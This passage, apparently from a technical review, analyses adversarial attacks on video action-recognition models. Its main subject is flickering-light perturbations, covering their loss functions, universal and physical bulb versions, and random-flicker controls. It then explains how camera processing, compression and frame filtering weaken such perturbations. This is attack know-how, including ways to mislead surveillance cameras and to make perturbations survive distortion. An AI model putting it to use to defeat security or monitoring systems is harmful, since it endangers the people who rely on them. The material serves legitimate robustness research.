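$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \delta_{t,c}} = \sum_{h,w} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{t,h,w,c}}$$

Here $\delta_{t,c}$ is the offset for colour $c$ in frame $t$, and the sum runs over the frame's 50,176 pixels. Positive and negative terms cancel, so if every pixel's gradient had the same size and a random sign, the sum would typically be about √50,176 = 224 times as large as one term, instead of 50,176 times. The offset would then have to be about 224 times as large as a pixel-by-pixel perturbation to raise the loss by the same amount. Real gradients probably cancel less, since neighbouring pixels often have gradients of the same sign.

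A flickering perturbation can still create false change over time. The attack in the earlier two-frame example of a lamp switching on was a flickering perturbation, because each frame had only one pixel and the attack brightened the first frame and darkened the second. Filters that span several frames can respond to such a change at every pixel, even where nothing in the picture moves.

### A loss that stops once the label has changed

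To find the 270 values, the attacker solves:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\big(\beta_1 D_1(\delta) + \beta_2 D_2(\delta)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(x_n+\delta,\ y_n)$$

$N$ is the number of videos on which one perturbation has to work. $D_1$ penalises large offsets and $D_2$ penalises rapid changes between frames. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ balance these two penalties, and $\lambda$ sets their combined weight relative to the goal of changing the label.

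The last term differs from the cross-entropy loss in most of the attacks above. It compares the probability $Q_y$ of the correct label with that of the strongest wrong one:

$$g = Q_y - \max_{i \neq y} Q_i + m \qquad \ell = \max\big(0,\ \min(g^2/m,\ g)\big)$$

The margin $m$ is the lead that the attacker wants the wrong label to have. With a margin of 0.05, if the correct label has a probability of 0.80 and the next one 0.10, then $g$ and the loss are both 0.75. The loss is 0.05 when the two labels are equally probable, 0.008 when the wrong label leads by 0.03, and zero once its lead reaches 0.05.

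From then on only the penalties matter, so the optimisation shrinks the perturbation. In one run that Pony, Naeh and Mannor plotted, the label changed at step 40, while the perturbation was still growing. The perturbation then shrank, and by step 600 the wrong label led by exactly 0.05. The squared term makes the loss fade gradually, because an abrupt switch between success and failure had made the optimisation unstable.

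The finished perturbation is therefore close to the weakest one the search can find for that video. This helps to hide it, but the attack could fail if anything between the lamp and the model weakens the flicker even slightly.

### Thickness and roughness

The two penalties are:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\delta_{t,c}^2 \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}\Big[(\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c})^2 + (\delta_{t+1,c}-2\delta_{t,c}+\delta_{t-1,c})^2\Big]$$

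$T$ is the number of frames. The first square in $D_2$ measures the difference between the offsets of successive frames, which a viewer sees as flicker. The second measures how abruptly that difference changes, so penalising it suppresses spikes. Both also compare the last frame with the first, so that the pattern can repeat without a jump.

Pony, Naeh and Mannor report their results using two simpler measures. Thickness is the average absolute offset, and roughness is the average absolute difference between successive frames. Both are percentages of the full pixel range, so 1 per cent is about 2.6 grey levels.

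If the offsets alternate between +10 and −10 grey levels from frame to frame, the thickness is 10 and the roughness is 20. If they instead climb from −10 to +10 and back in steps of one, the thickness is 5 and the roughness is 1. $D_2$ is 2,000 squared grey levels for the first perturbation and 1.2 for the second, so the penalty strongly favours slow colour changes over rapid blinking.

A perturbation that varies more smoothly from frame to frame generally has to be larger to change the label. Pony, Naeh and Mannor showed this on two videos by penalising only the perturbation's size or only its roughness. They chose one of the videos, which shows someone juggling balls, because it was hard to attack.

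| Video | Penalty in use | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juggling balls | Thickness only | 2.97% (8) | 4.84% (12) |
| Juggling balls | Roughness only | 7.45% (19) | 2.20% (6) |
| Second video | Thickness only | 0.87% (2) | 1.24% (3) |
| Second video | Roughness only | 1.66% (4) | 0.60% (2) |

They found the perturbation less noticeable in the smoother juggling video, although it was two and a half times as thick. This was their own impression rather than the result of a viewer test, and viewers in *Just One Moment* easily noticed flicker.

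### From one known video to any video at any moment

In the main experiments, Pony, Naeh and Mannor gave both penalties equal weight and attacked I3D on Kinetics-400. They excluded videos that the model already misclassified. They first computed a separate perturbation for each of several hundred videos, then one for each of 100 kinds of action. They also computed a single universal perturbation from about 20,000 videos and tested it on 5,000 others.

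That universal perturbation still had to start on the first frame of the clip. To remove this requirement, they shifted the perturbation by a random number of frames for each video during training and testing. Li and colleagues had used the same random shifts to counter the boundary effect.

| What the attacker knows in advance | Success rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video | 100% | 1.0% (3) | 0.83% (2) |
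| The kind of action | 90.2% | 13.0% (33) | 10.6% (27) |
| When the clip begins | 93.0% | 15.5% (40) | 15.7% (40) |
| Neither the video nor when the clip begins | 83.1% | 18.0% (46) | 14.0% (36) |

The perturbation in the first row is small. Its average offset of 3 grey levels is within the range of the whole-frame attacks, many of which allow 4 or 8. But the attacker needs the finished video, and anyone who has it can usually edit the file directly.

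The last row applies to someone who wants to disrupt a camera's view of a room. Its average offset of 46 grey levels is 18 times the single-video figure. On a mid-grey wall with a pixel value of 128, pixel values would swing between about 82 and 174. The roughness figure means the whole picture shifts by an average of 36 grey levels from one frame to the next. The success rate is also 17 points lower than for single videos.

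Most of the increase in thickness comes from not knowing the video. Removing the need for alignment adds only about 6 grey levels, though it also lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. Knowing the kind of action reduces thickness less than one might expect, as a perturbation for a single action still averaged 33 grey levels. Its success rate also varied widely between actions, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 percentage points.

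Thickness is the average offset, and the largest offsets are bigger. The 93.0 per cent result came from a perturbation that Pony, Naeh and Mannor limited to 20 per cent of the pixel range, or 51 grey levels. Its average offset is more than three-quarters of that limit, so the offsets were at or near the limit for much of the clip.

They repeated part of the experiment on three smaller networks. Single-video attacks on one of them, R(2+1)D, succeeded 93.0 per cent of the time at a thickness of 2.4 per cent, or 6 grey levels. Universal perturbations succeeded on 77.1 to 90.3 per cent of videos at a thickness of about 18 per cent. Their roughness was 21.0 to 25.5 per cent, much higher than that of the I3D perturbation. These networks take only 16 frames, so the attacker has only 48 values to change.

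### How much random flicker achieves

A lamp that flashes strongly enough might confuse a video model whatever its pattern, so Pony, Naeh and Mannor compared their universal perturbation with three random ones. The first drew each offset uniformly from the range between the universal perturbation's lowest and highest values. The second picked each offset at random from those two extremes. The third shuffled the universal perturbation's values across frames and colours. The table gives success rates on I3D for four limits on the largest offset.

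| Largest offset allowed | Computed | Random extremes | Shuffled values | Uniformly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (13) | 26.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| 10% (26) | 58.4% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| 15% (38) | 78.1% | 34.2% | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| 20% (51) | 93.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 32.1% |

The computed perturbation succeeded about twice as often as the strongest random one at every limit. The shuffled version is the cleanest comparison because it contains the same 270 numbers and so has the same thickness. At the 20 per cent limit, shuffling cut the success rate from 93.0 to 42.0 per cent, so the attack depends heavily on which colour shift falls on which frame.

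The same table shows that part of the headline figure requires no knowledge of the model. At 51 grey levels, flicker that switched at random between two extremes made I3D misclassify almost half of the videos it had previously got right. A wrong label under a flashing lamp is therefore weak evidence that a computed pattern caused the error.

At lower limits, universal flicker is a weak attack even when the attacker knows the model. With offsets of up to 13 grey levels, it succeeded on only about a quarter of videos. Kim and colleagues' universal whole-frame perturbation, with a limit of 16 grey levels, had an average success rate of 79.6 per cent on Kinetics-400 against models it hadn't been computed for. The two figures come from different models and counting rules, but one would expect a large gap like this when all the pixels in a frame have to change together.

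### Transfer between three similar networks

Pony, Naeh and Mannor tested transfer between the three smaller networks. R3D uses three-dimensional filters throughout, R(2+1)D splits each of these into a spatial filter and a temporal one, and MC3 uses three-dimensional filters only in its early layers. The table gives success rates at the 20 per cent limit.

| Perturbation | Tested on R(2+1)D | Tested on R3D | Tested on MC3 |
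|---|---|---|---|
| Computed on R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 74.6% | 59.2% |
| Computed on R3D | 58.5% | 90.3% | 60.7% |
| Computed on MC3 | 55.8% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Strongest random control | 42.0% | 57.6% | 47.1% |

The transfer rate of 74.6 per cent was only 17 points above the 57.6 per cent that random flicker achieved on the same network. Across all six pairs, a perturbation from another network beat the strongest random control by only 12 to 17 points. At the 5 per cent limit, the advantage ranged from 1 to 15 points. Some of this advantage may be noise, because the success rate of random flicker on R3D varied by several points from one random pattern to another.

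The three networks are also similar, each with 18 layers, the same training data and the same input of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. I3D takes longer clips with larger frames, so Pony, Naeh and Mannor didn't test transfer between it and the others. Their results therefore don't cover an attacker who doesn't know the model's clip length.

### The demonstration with a coloured bulb

For the physical demonstration, Pony, Naeh and Mannor filmed a person performing actions in a room lit by a colour-changing bulb. The camera recorded 25 frames per second, and a computer ran I3D about twice a second on the latest 90 frames, which covered 3.6 seconds.

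The computed offsets are both positive and negative, but a lamp can't subtract light from a room. The researchers therefore varied the bulb's brightness above and below a baseline of about half its maximum. They also favoured smooth patterns, because the bulb takes time to change colour, and adjusted the colours to suit the camera. For this attack to work, the attacker must control a light source strong enough to change the appearance of the whole scene.

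They used I3D, whose parameters they knew, for two kinds of attack. In the scene-based attack, they first recorded the scene without any flicker and computed a perturbation for that recording, designed to work at any alignment. They then played the pattern through the bulb during a similar scene, with the person in different clothes and a different position. They describe this perturbation as small but don't give its thickness.

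In a graph of one scene-based case, I3D correctly labels a person ironing before the attack. Once the bulb starts to flicker, the probability of "ironing" falls and the probability of "drawing" rises until it becomes the top label. The change is delayed because the 90-frame buffer still contains footage from before the flicker, and the correct label returns with a similar delay after the flicker stops.

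In the universal version, the researchers did not know the scene or the action beforehand. They posted example videos of this attack and say that people can see the pattern. They suggest that the attack could still matter where nobody watches the footage, or where an operator would notice the flicker but not suspect an attack.

The demonstration shows that light from a bulb can change I3D's label in at least some recordings. Pony, Naeh and Mannor don't report how many actions, people or positions they tried, or how often the attack failed, so nobody can calculate a physical success rate. They also show no physical trial with random flicker, which caused many errors by itself in the digital tests. The 83.1 per cent for universal flicker at any alignment can't be used as a physical success rate, because it applies only if every pixel shifts by exactly the computed offset, which doesn't happen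 when light falls on real surfaces.

### The 93 per cent figure in a later survey

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) describe the attack as the only recent one to have worked on action recognition in the physical world. They write in a figure caption that flickering a colour bulb can mislead I3D, R3D and MC3 "at a 93% fooling ratio".

That figure is for I3D only and comes from the digital experiments, in which the researchers added exact offsets to stored videos. The digital results were 90.3 per cent for R3D and 77.1 per cent for MC3. Pony, Naeh and Mannor tested only I3D in the room and reported no success rate there.

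Nguyen and colleagues also write that the offset is practically unnoticed by a human observer. This may be true of the perturbations for single videos, which average 3 grey levels, but not of the universal perturbation behind the 93 per cent, which averages 40. Together, the caption and the description suggest that a light people don't notice can defeat several models almost every time. The original experiments never achieved all of this at once, even digitally.

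Another survey, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), more accurately describes the method as using an LED to control the ambient light, which can be represented by three numbers per frame. This still treats the light as a uniform offset, as the original researchers did in their calculations.

### Digital tests by other researchers

Several groups have since run flickering attacks on stored videos. They confirmed that flicker can make video models fail, but found it weaker than attacks that change pixels individually.

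*Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) compared five attacks on a 101-layer convolutional network, using 100 videos from UCF-101. The network classified 93.0 per cent of them correctly before the attacks. Flicker reduced its accuracy to 42.3 per cent, averaged over three settings. Three of the other attacks reduced it to zero, and the fourth, which changes only a rectangular region of the frame, reduced it to 7.0 per cent.

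Flicker was also the hardest of the five attacks to defend against with the methods tested. Compressing the videos restored accuracy to about 50 per cent against two of the other attacks, but under flicker it left accuracy at 40.3 per cent, slightly lower than without the defence. Compression removes fine detail but largely preserves a frame's overall colour, which probably explains the difference. Training the network on the other four attacks raised its accuracy under flicker to only 53.1 per cent.

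Hwang and colleagues included flicker in their tests of frame shuffling but don't state the maximum offset they allowed. The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-400 videos that all four models had classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | No defence | Removing noise | Shuffling frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 29.3% | 36.8% | 82.8% |
| SlowFast | 36.1% | 46.4% | 80.4% |
| ir-CSN | 31.9% | 40.8% | 71.2% |
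| X3D | 36.7% | 56.3% | 73.3% |

On the same videos, the dense whole-frame attack had left accuracy at 8.3 per cent or less. Removing noise helps only moderately against flicker, since a uniform tint contains no fine pattern for the software to remove. Shuffling helps much more, which agrees with the original experiment, where rearranging the 270 values more than halved the success rate. Pony, Naeh and Mannor trained their alignment-free perturbation on shifts that keep its frames in order, so its training gives no reason to expect it to survive shuffling.

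Flicker also appears to work only when it covers most of the clip. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) tested a version confined to very few frames. On UCF-101, it succeeded on 1.15 per cent of videos against I3D and 48.48 per cent against a CNN and LSTM. The higher rate fits the earlier finding that a recurrent network can carry a disturbance forward from a single frame. The lower rate suggests that an occasional flash of light would have very little effect on I3D.

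### Later attacks with light

In *NetFlick*, Chang, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) also used a coloured bulb, but their main target was a video compression system that uses neural networks to predict each frame from earlier ones. The flicker makes successive frames harder to predict, so the system needs more data and reproduces the picture less faithfully.

They also tested whether the decompressed videos misled I3D, SlowFast and TPN on hand gestures from the Jester dataset. In the digital tests, perturbations computed for each video caused errors 96.3 to 98.1 per cent of the time. Universal perturbations, computed on a different classifier from the one attacked, caused errors 83.3 to 86.1 per cent of the time. Each offset was limited to 0.2, which equals 51 grey levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1 and 26 if it runs from −1 to 1.

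These success rates are high, but they don't isolate the effect of flicker on the classifier, because the attack also degrades the compression and a damaged picture is harder to recognise in any case. Chang and colleagues compared their perturbations with random flicker for the compression system but not for the classifiers.

Chang and colleagues report only compression results from their physical test, with no classification results, so their work doesn't replicate the 2021 demonstration. The flickering bulb lowered picture quality by up to 6.5 decibels and increased the amount of data by up to 1.6 times. In the digital tests, random flicker had also increased the data by an average of 1.6 times. The conditions differed too much for a direct comparison, but the physical result doesn't show that the computed pattern had more effect than random flicker would have had.

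No preprint up to 2026 appears to repeat it and report a physical success rate either, though a journal paper or a company's internal work may include such a test. None of the flicker experiments above included a transformer such as VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2, or a language model that takes video as input.

Other researchers have used light against models that take still images. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes an LED that flickers too fast for people to see. The LED is less conspicuous than a universal flickering perturbation, but it targets face recognition, which doesn't depend on how a scene changes over several seconds.

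The closest evidence on newer models also comes from still images. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) tested five vision-language models and found that illumination changes chosen to cause errors lowered their scores by 10.5 to 16.3 points, while random changes lowered them by about 3 to 10 points. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 78.60 to 69.04 under random lighting and to 63.73 under the most damaging lighting, so random lighting, with no optimisation, caused a drop nearly two-thirds as large.

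## What happens to a perturbation between the scene and the model

An attacker in front of a camera can only change the light that enters the lens, which the camera and its software then convert into pixel values. Each stage of this conversion can weaken the perturbation or shift it out of place. Shifts usually reduce the attack's effect more, because a small perturbation works by matching the sign of the model's gradient at each pixel.

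Researchers first encountered this problem with still images. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and ran the photographs through an app that used Google's Inception network. Nguyen and colleagues call this the first demonstration that such attacks can work in the physical world, and report that the network misclassified a large fraction of the images. But each print contained the whole picture, so the perturbation could not shift relative to the image. In their main measurements, Kurakin and colleagues also used printed markers to crop and straighten each photograph automatically.

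A year later, Jiajun Lu and colleagues photographed perturbed stop signs from different distances and angles, and the networks they tested still recognised the signs in most of the pictures. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues responded in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) with expectation over transformation, which Hwang and colleagues later used against frame shuffling. Athalye and colleagues used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image network labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints. All these networks are now old, and none classified video.

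Later papers often take the difficulty for granted. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, write that whole-frame perturbations are usually hard to apply in the physical world, and Nguyen and colleagues write that imaging conditions quickly weaken their effect. Neither paper measures how much of a perturbation each stage removes.

### From light to pixel values

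A digital attack adds the perturbation to the clip:

$$x' = x + \delta$$

For an attacker who shines extra light into a scene, a simple equation for one frame is:

$$x' = Q\Big(G \cdot k * \big[r\,(a + e)\big] + n\Big), \qquad e \ge 0$$

Here $a$ is the light already falling on a surface, $e$ is the light the attacker adds, and $r$ is the surface's reflectance, the share of light it sends back. $k*$ is blurring by the lens. $G$ is the camera's gain, which depends on its exposure and white balance, $n$ is sensor noise, and $Q$ rounds the result to a whole grey level. Compression, resizing and frame sampling follow.

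Leaving out noise and rounding, the attacker's contribution to the picture is:

$$\delta_{\text{camera}} = G \cdot k * (r\,e)$$

The attacker controls only $e$ in this expression, and $e$ cannot be negative. A printed pattern instead changes $r$ on one object, but its image passes through the same camera.

How much weakening an attack can withstand depends on the model. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) measured this for detectors that judge whether a video is AI-generated. When the detectors were built on an encoder trained to resist attacks, raising the perturbation limit from 1 to 4 grey levels let the attack move their scores 3.8 to 4.4 times as far, so halving a perturbation would roughly halve its effect.

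By their estimate, a typical clip changed label at a perturbation of 0.08 grey levels with a detector called STREAM, and at 5.3 to 8.4 grey levels with the detectors on the resistant encoder. Weakening alone may not protect a model as sensitive as STREAM, because a perturbation of 4 grey levels could lose 98 per cent of its strength and still mislead it, provided that every sign still matched.

### Light on dark and pale surfaces

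Whole-frame attacks change pixels across the picture, but a lamp or projector lights only the surfaces in front of it. Its light does not reach areas in shadow and barely affects the sky, a bright window or a television screen. Chang and colleagues mention 2021 work by Lovisotto and colleagues, who projected perturbations onto real objects. This kind of attack covers the object and leaves the rest of the frame unchanged.

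Even where the projected light reaches a surface, its effect depends on how much of it the surface reflects. Suppose a room has 100 units of light, a white wall reflects 80 per cent of it and a black coat 5 per cent, and the camera records 2.5 grey levels for each unit of reflected light. The wall then has a pixel value of 200 and the coat 12.5. If a projector adds 5 units of light to both, the wall's pixel value rises by 10 and the coat's by 0.625.

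| Surface | Before | After | Change | Change with a typical tone curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wall | 200 | 210 | +10 | +5.1 |
| Black coat | 12.5 | 13.1 | +0.6 | +1.5 |

The last column allows for the tone curve that most cameras apply, which brightens dark areas. The curve narrows the gap between the two surfaces but doesn't close it. Without it, a change of 4 grey levels takes 2 units of light on the wall and 32 on the coat. The colour of a surface also matters, since a red jersey reflects little of the blue light an attacker might shine on it.

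The gradient-sign method must also darken about half of the pixel values, which extra light cannot do. The attacker can vary the light around a steady baseline, as in the bulb demonstration, but the baseline must be at least as large as the reduction. Darkening the coat by 4 grey levels requires a baseline of 32 units. If the same lamp lights the wall, the baseline alone would raise the wall's value from 200 to 264, above the maximum of 255. A projector could aim more light at the coat than at the wall, but it would have to follow the coat whenever the wearer moved.

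Changing a pixel by adding light takes more light in a brighter scene. If we ignore the tone curve, raising a mid-grey pixel from 128 to 132 takes about 3 per cent more light. An overcast sky gives roughly twenty times as much light as office lamps, so the same change takes about twenty times as much added light outdoors.

### A pattern displaced by one pixel

The light must also land in the right place. In a row of eight pixels, the model's gradient might have the signs + + − − + + − −. The attacker projects a matching pattern of ±4 grey levels, using a steady baseline to produce the negative values. The table shows each change multiplied by the sign of the gradient, and the sum of the results.

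| Position of the pattern | Changes to the eight pixels | Signs that match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | +4 +4 −4 −4 +4 +4 −4 −4 | 8 | +32 |
| One pixel to the right | −4 +4 +4 −4 −4 +4 +4 −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two pixels to the right | −4 −4 +4 +4 −4 −4 +4 +4 | 0 | −32 |

Shifting the pattern by one pixel removes its effect completely, and shifting it by two makes the model more confident in the correct label. Each pixel changes by 4 grey levels in every row, so the pattern would look equally strong to a viewer. Real gradients don't repeat this neatly, and a shifted pattern usually behaves more like random noise.

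One pixel of the model's input can cover a few centimetres of the scene. If C3D's 112-pixel-wide input shows 5.6 metres of a wall, each pixel covers 5 centimetres. Suppose the camera is 5 metres from this wall and the projector is a metre to the camera's side. When a person steps a metre in front of the wall, the light that would have reached the middle of the wall lands on them instead. Because the projector and camera are in different positions, this part of the pattern appears five pixels from its intended place in the clip.

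Changing the distance also changes the scale. If the camera moves to twice its original distance from a printed or projected pattern, each pixel covers an area that previously filled a two-by-two block of pixels. When the perturbation values in that block are a random mixture of +4 and −4 grey levels, their average is typically about 2 grey levels in either direction, and the averaged pattern no longer matches the gradient for the new view.

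Putting the pattern on a person makes the attack harder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a person's joints distort any pattern on the body, and that movement changes the pattern's angle, its distance from the camera and which parts of it are visible. A surveillance system may also film the same person with several cameras, each with a different view.

### Exposure, focus and noise

Cameras adjust their gain to keep the average brightness steady. If a lamp makes the whole scene 10 per cent brighter and stays on, automatic exposure reduces the gain by about the same proportion, and most of the change disappears from the picture. White balance similarly removes most of a lasting tint. If the lamp lights only one wall, the camera compensates by darkening the rest of the frame, including areas the attacker meant to leave alone.

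These adjustments take time, so they remove slow changes much better than rapid ones. This works against the flickering perturbations described earlier, whose designers favoured smooth changes because viewers notice them less. The camera has time to correct a tint that drifts over several seconds. An attacker could change the light faster than the camera can adjust, but people would then notice the flicker more easily.

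A slightly unfocused lens mixes neighbouring pixels, which removes fine patterns and leaves broad ones. If each pixel becomes the average of a three-by-three block, a fine chequerboard of +4 and −4 grey levels shrinks to +0.4 and −0.4, while a uniform change of 4 stays at 4. Gradient-based attacks usually produce fine patterns, so blur weakens their perturbations more than it weakens a change in overall colour.

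Sensor noise weakens a perturbation less than the size of the noise suggests. In dim light, noise may change each pixel value by several grey levels, but the changes are randomly positive or negative, so their effects on the loss largely cancel over hundreds of thousands of values. The perturbation's effect remains. However, many cameras reduce noise by smoothing the picture or blending successive frames, which also removes fine or rapidly changing patterns.

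### Reading the picture row by row

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which starts exposing the top row of the picture slightly before the bottom one. A light that changes during this interval affects each row differently, so a flicker meant to change every pixel in a frame by the same amount produces bands instead.

Suppose a lamp switches between +10 and −10 grey levels every 40 milliseconds, once per frame at 25 frames per second. Each row of the sensor collects light for 20 milliseconds, and the bottom row starts 20 milliseconds after the top one. If the lamp switches 20 milliseconds after the top row starts, the top row receives only the old colour, the bottom row only the new one, and the middle row equal amounts of both.

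The recorded frame then runs from +10 at the top through 0 in the middle to −10 at the bottom, so its average offset is zero. The next frame runs in the opposite order. The clip still contains a disturbance that varies over time, but not the one the attacker computed. To avoid the bands, the attacker would have to switch the lamp when no row is collecting light, which means synchronising it with a camera they don't control.

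A rolling shutter can also help a different kind of attack. The LED in the face recognition attack mentioned earlier flickers too fast for people to see, but the shutter's row-by-row readout turns the flicker into stripes in the image.

Filming a perturbed video from a screen combines several of these losses, and differences in timing add another. If the video and the camera both run at 25 frames per second, and the camera exposes every pixel at once for 20 milliseconds, an exposure that begins at a random moment has a 50% chance of capturing parts of two video frames. With a rolling shutter, some rows may record one frame and others the next. Published video experiments have rarely isolated the effects of exposure, white balance or row-by-row readout, so there are few success rates to compare with these calculations.

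### Rounding and compression

An increase of 0.4 in a pixel value of 120 disappears when the camera rounds the value to a whole grey level. Sensor noise reduces this loss. If noise makes the recorded value vary between 119, 120 and 121, the added 0.4 makes the higher values slightly more common, and some of the change survives when the model combines many pixels.

Rounding does not stop larger perturbations. Cakiroglu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they saved the clip in whole grey levels. Even so, changes of 1 grey level hid nearly every generated clip from the detectors without special protection against attacks.

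The effect of compression on a perturbation is harder to predict. A codec, the software that compresses a video, divides each frame into blocks and looks for a similar block in another frame. It stores the position of the match and the remaining difference, expressed as coarsely rounded coefficients for patterns of varying fineness. Most consumer video also keeps only one colour value for every four pixels, so fine patterns in colour disappear sooner than fine patterns in brightness.

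In a flat part of the picture, for example, a uniform change of 4 grey levels across an 8×8 pixel block produces a single coefficient of 32. Random changes of +4 and −4 have the same L-infinity norm but produce 64 coefficients with a typical size of 4. If the codec rounds every coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, the uniform change survives almost intact, but nearly 80 per cent of the random pattern's coefficients become zero. Compression therefore removes more of the fine, noise-like patterns used in most whole-frame attacks than it does of flicker, as Kinfu and Vidal's results suggested.

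A perturbation can also change the codec's choice of matching block. Cakiroglu and colleagues compared the best and second-best match for each block and found a median difference of only 0.15 to 0.34 grey levels. With perturbations limited to 1 grey level, they could guarantee an unchanged match for only 5 to 11 per cent of blocks. This is a serious problem for detectors that use the matches directly, but less serious for an action recognition model that uses the decoded pixels, because the codec also stores the difference between each block and its match.

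Cakiroglu and colleagues tested compression by re-encoding their successful attacks with H.264, a common codec, at its default quality. Of the attacks that had hidden generated clips from the detector STREAM, 74 per cent still worked. Few attacks had succeeded against Tau-Anchor, the more resistant detector they propose, but 84 per cent of those still worked. Converting the clips to 360 pixels, as a video platform might, stopped more of the attacks.

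A defender therefore can't count on compression to remove a perturbation. The high survival rates may partly reflect how sensitive some of these detectors are, since a change of 1 grey level is about twelve times what a typical clip needs to get past STREAM. The researchers also added the perturbations to stored clips that they had already compressed and resized, so none was lost earlier in the scene or the camera. A security camera that compresses its footage more heavily would probably remove more of the perturbation.

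### Resizing and frame sampling

When recognition software shrinks a frame from 1,080 pixels high to 256, each new pixel combines about 18 original ones, which typically reduces a random pattern of +4 and −4 grey levels to about 1 grey level. C3D uses smaller frames, 128 pixels high before cropping, so each new pixel combines about 71 original ones and the pattern shrinks to about half a grey level. The perturbation's details need to be several camera pixels wide to survive, and the attacker needs to know the size the frame will be shrunk to in order to choose that width.

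Frame sampling skips frames and starts clips at unknown points, as described earlier. Changing the frame rate adds a timing error that grows through the clip. To convert 30 frames per second to 25, simple software drops every sixth frame. A 16-frame clip made from the result spans 19 frames of the original, so if the first frame contains the intended part of the perturbation, the last contains a part three frames too late. Li and colleagues' lipstick perturbation failed when the whole pattern was three frames late, although here only the end of the clip would be that late.

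More complex software blends neighbouring frames when it changes the frame rate. For a perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 grey levels, the average of two neighbouring frames is:

$$\frac{(+4) + (-4)}{2} = 0$$

Blending two frames cancels a perturbation that adds 4 grey levels to one frame and subtracts 4 from the next. If it added 4 to both, their average would also be 4 levels higher. The action changes little over two frames, so a viewer may notice only a slight blur around moving objects.

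### Seven filters that act over time

In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well perturbations survive this kind of processing. They wanted to let people post videos of themselves that others could not use to generate new videos of them. Video generators first use an encoder to compress a clip into a smaller set of numbers, and the perturbation disrupts that step.

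The researchers applied seven filters to the perturbed videos and measured how much of the disruption remained. Writing $F$ for a filter and $v$ for the encoder, they define retention as:

$$\rho = \frac{\|v(F(x+\delta)) - v(F(x))\|_2^2}{\|v(x+\delta) - v(x)\|_2^2}$$

A value near 1 means the perturbation disrupts the encoder as much as before, and a value near 0 means it no longer has an effect. The table's entries are calculated from the definitions of the seven filters, using the example of +4 and −4. The calculation leaves out the ends of the clip and assumes that halving the frame rate keeps every second frame unchanged.

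| Filter | What happens to each frame | Result for +4, −4, +4, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-frame average | Averaged with the next frame | 0 |
| Neighbour average | Replaced by the average of the frames before and after | −4, +4, −4, +4 |
| Five-frame average | Averaged with two frames on each side | +0.8, −0.8, +0.8, −0.8 |
| Gaussian | Averaged with six frames on each side, the nearest counting most | About 0 |
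| Low-pass | Stripped of rapid changes over time | 0 |
| Halved frame rate | Kept, or filled in from the frames that were kept | +4 throughout |
| Random dropping | Replaced by the nearest remaining frame in 30 per cent of cases | Wrong sign in about a quarter of frames |

The neighbour average keeps the full strength of the perturbation but reverses every sign. Halving the frame rate also keeps its strength but removes its variation over time. Measuring only the perturbation's size would not reveal the damage in either case.

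When Huang and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each frame, all seven filters reduced its retention to nearly zero. The perturbation's pixel values shrank less. If the perturbations in neighbouring frames are unrelated, averaging two frames only halves the squared size. The near-total loss of effect suggests that the disruption depended on each frame having its own pattern, as expected from the sign argument.

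They also tested a perturbation computed jointly for all the frames of a video, which is closer to the dense attacks on action recognition models. They measured its effect by comparing each original video with the encoder's reconstruction of the perturbed one, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). A higher PSNR means a more faithful reconstruction, and so a less effective perturbation. For unperturbed videos, the PSNR was 36.94 decibels.

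| Filter | PSNR, perturbation for one video | PSNR, perturbation designed to be consistent over time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.19 | 12.17 |
| Five-frame average | 26.21 | 14.66 |
| Gaussian | 32.82 | 14.49 |
| Low-pass | 34.66 | 14.23 |

The perturbation for one video did more damage than the consistent version before filtering, but a filter removed most of its effect. The consistent version builds each frame partly from the average of the earlier ones, so neighbouring frames have much in common, and its training included two-frame averaging. It lost little under the three filters in the table, none of which the researchers had used in training. Cropping a video to fewer frames could also defeat a perturbation computed for its full length. In one example, keeping only the last 9 of 25 frames removed most of the protection.

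The effect of averaging applies directly to action recognition, because averaging acts on the pixels before any model receives them. It shrinks a rapidly changing perturbation by the same amount whichever model follows. The retention values do not carry over, because they describe the encoders of two video generators, LTX-2.3 and Wan2.2. They also measure a distance between sets of numbers, whereas a classifier changes its label only when a perturbation pushes the clip past a threshold. All the tests used stored files, and the filters are stronger than the processing in many cameras.

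Keeping a perturbation consistent over time may weaken an attack more when the target is a classifier. Hwang and colleagues found that repeating one pattern in every frame weakened the attack on all four of their models. The attacker must therefore choose between a perturbation that survives averaging and one that fully exploits how the model responds to changes over time.

### Training over simulated distortions

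An attacker who expects these losses can include them in the calculation. Expectation over transformation does this by maximising the average loss over many random distortions:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tau(x+\delta),\ y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Each $\tau$ is one simulated distortion, such as a particular combination of shift, blur and change in brightness. For physical attacks, Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that places the pattern on an object in the picture, then randomly varies the lighting, blur, size and angle. It also adds a loss term that favours smooth, printable patterns.

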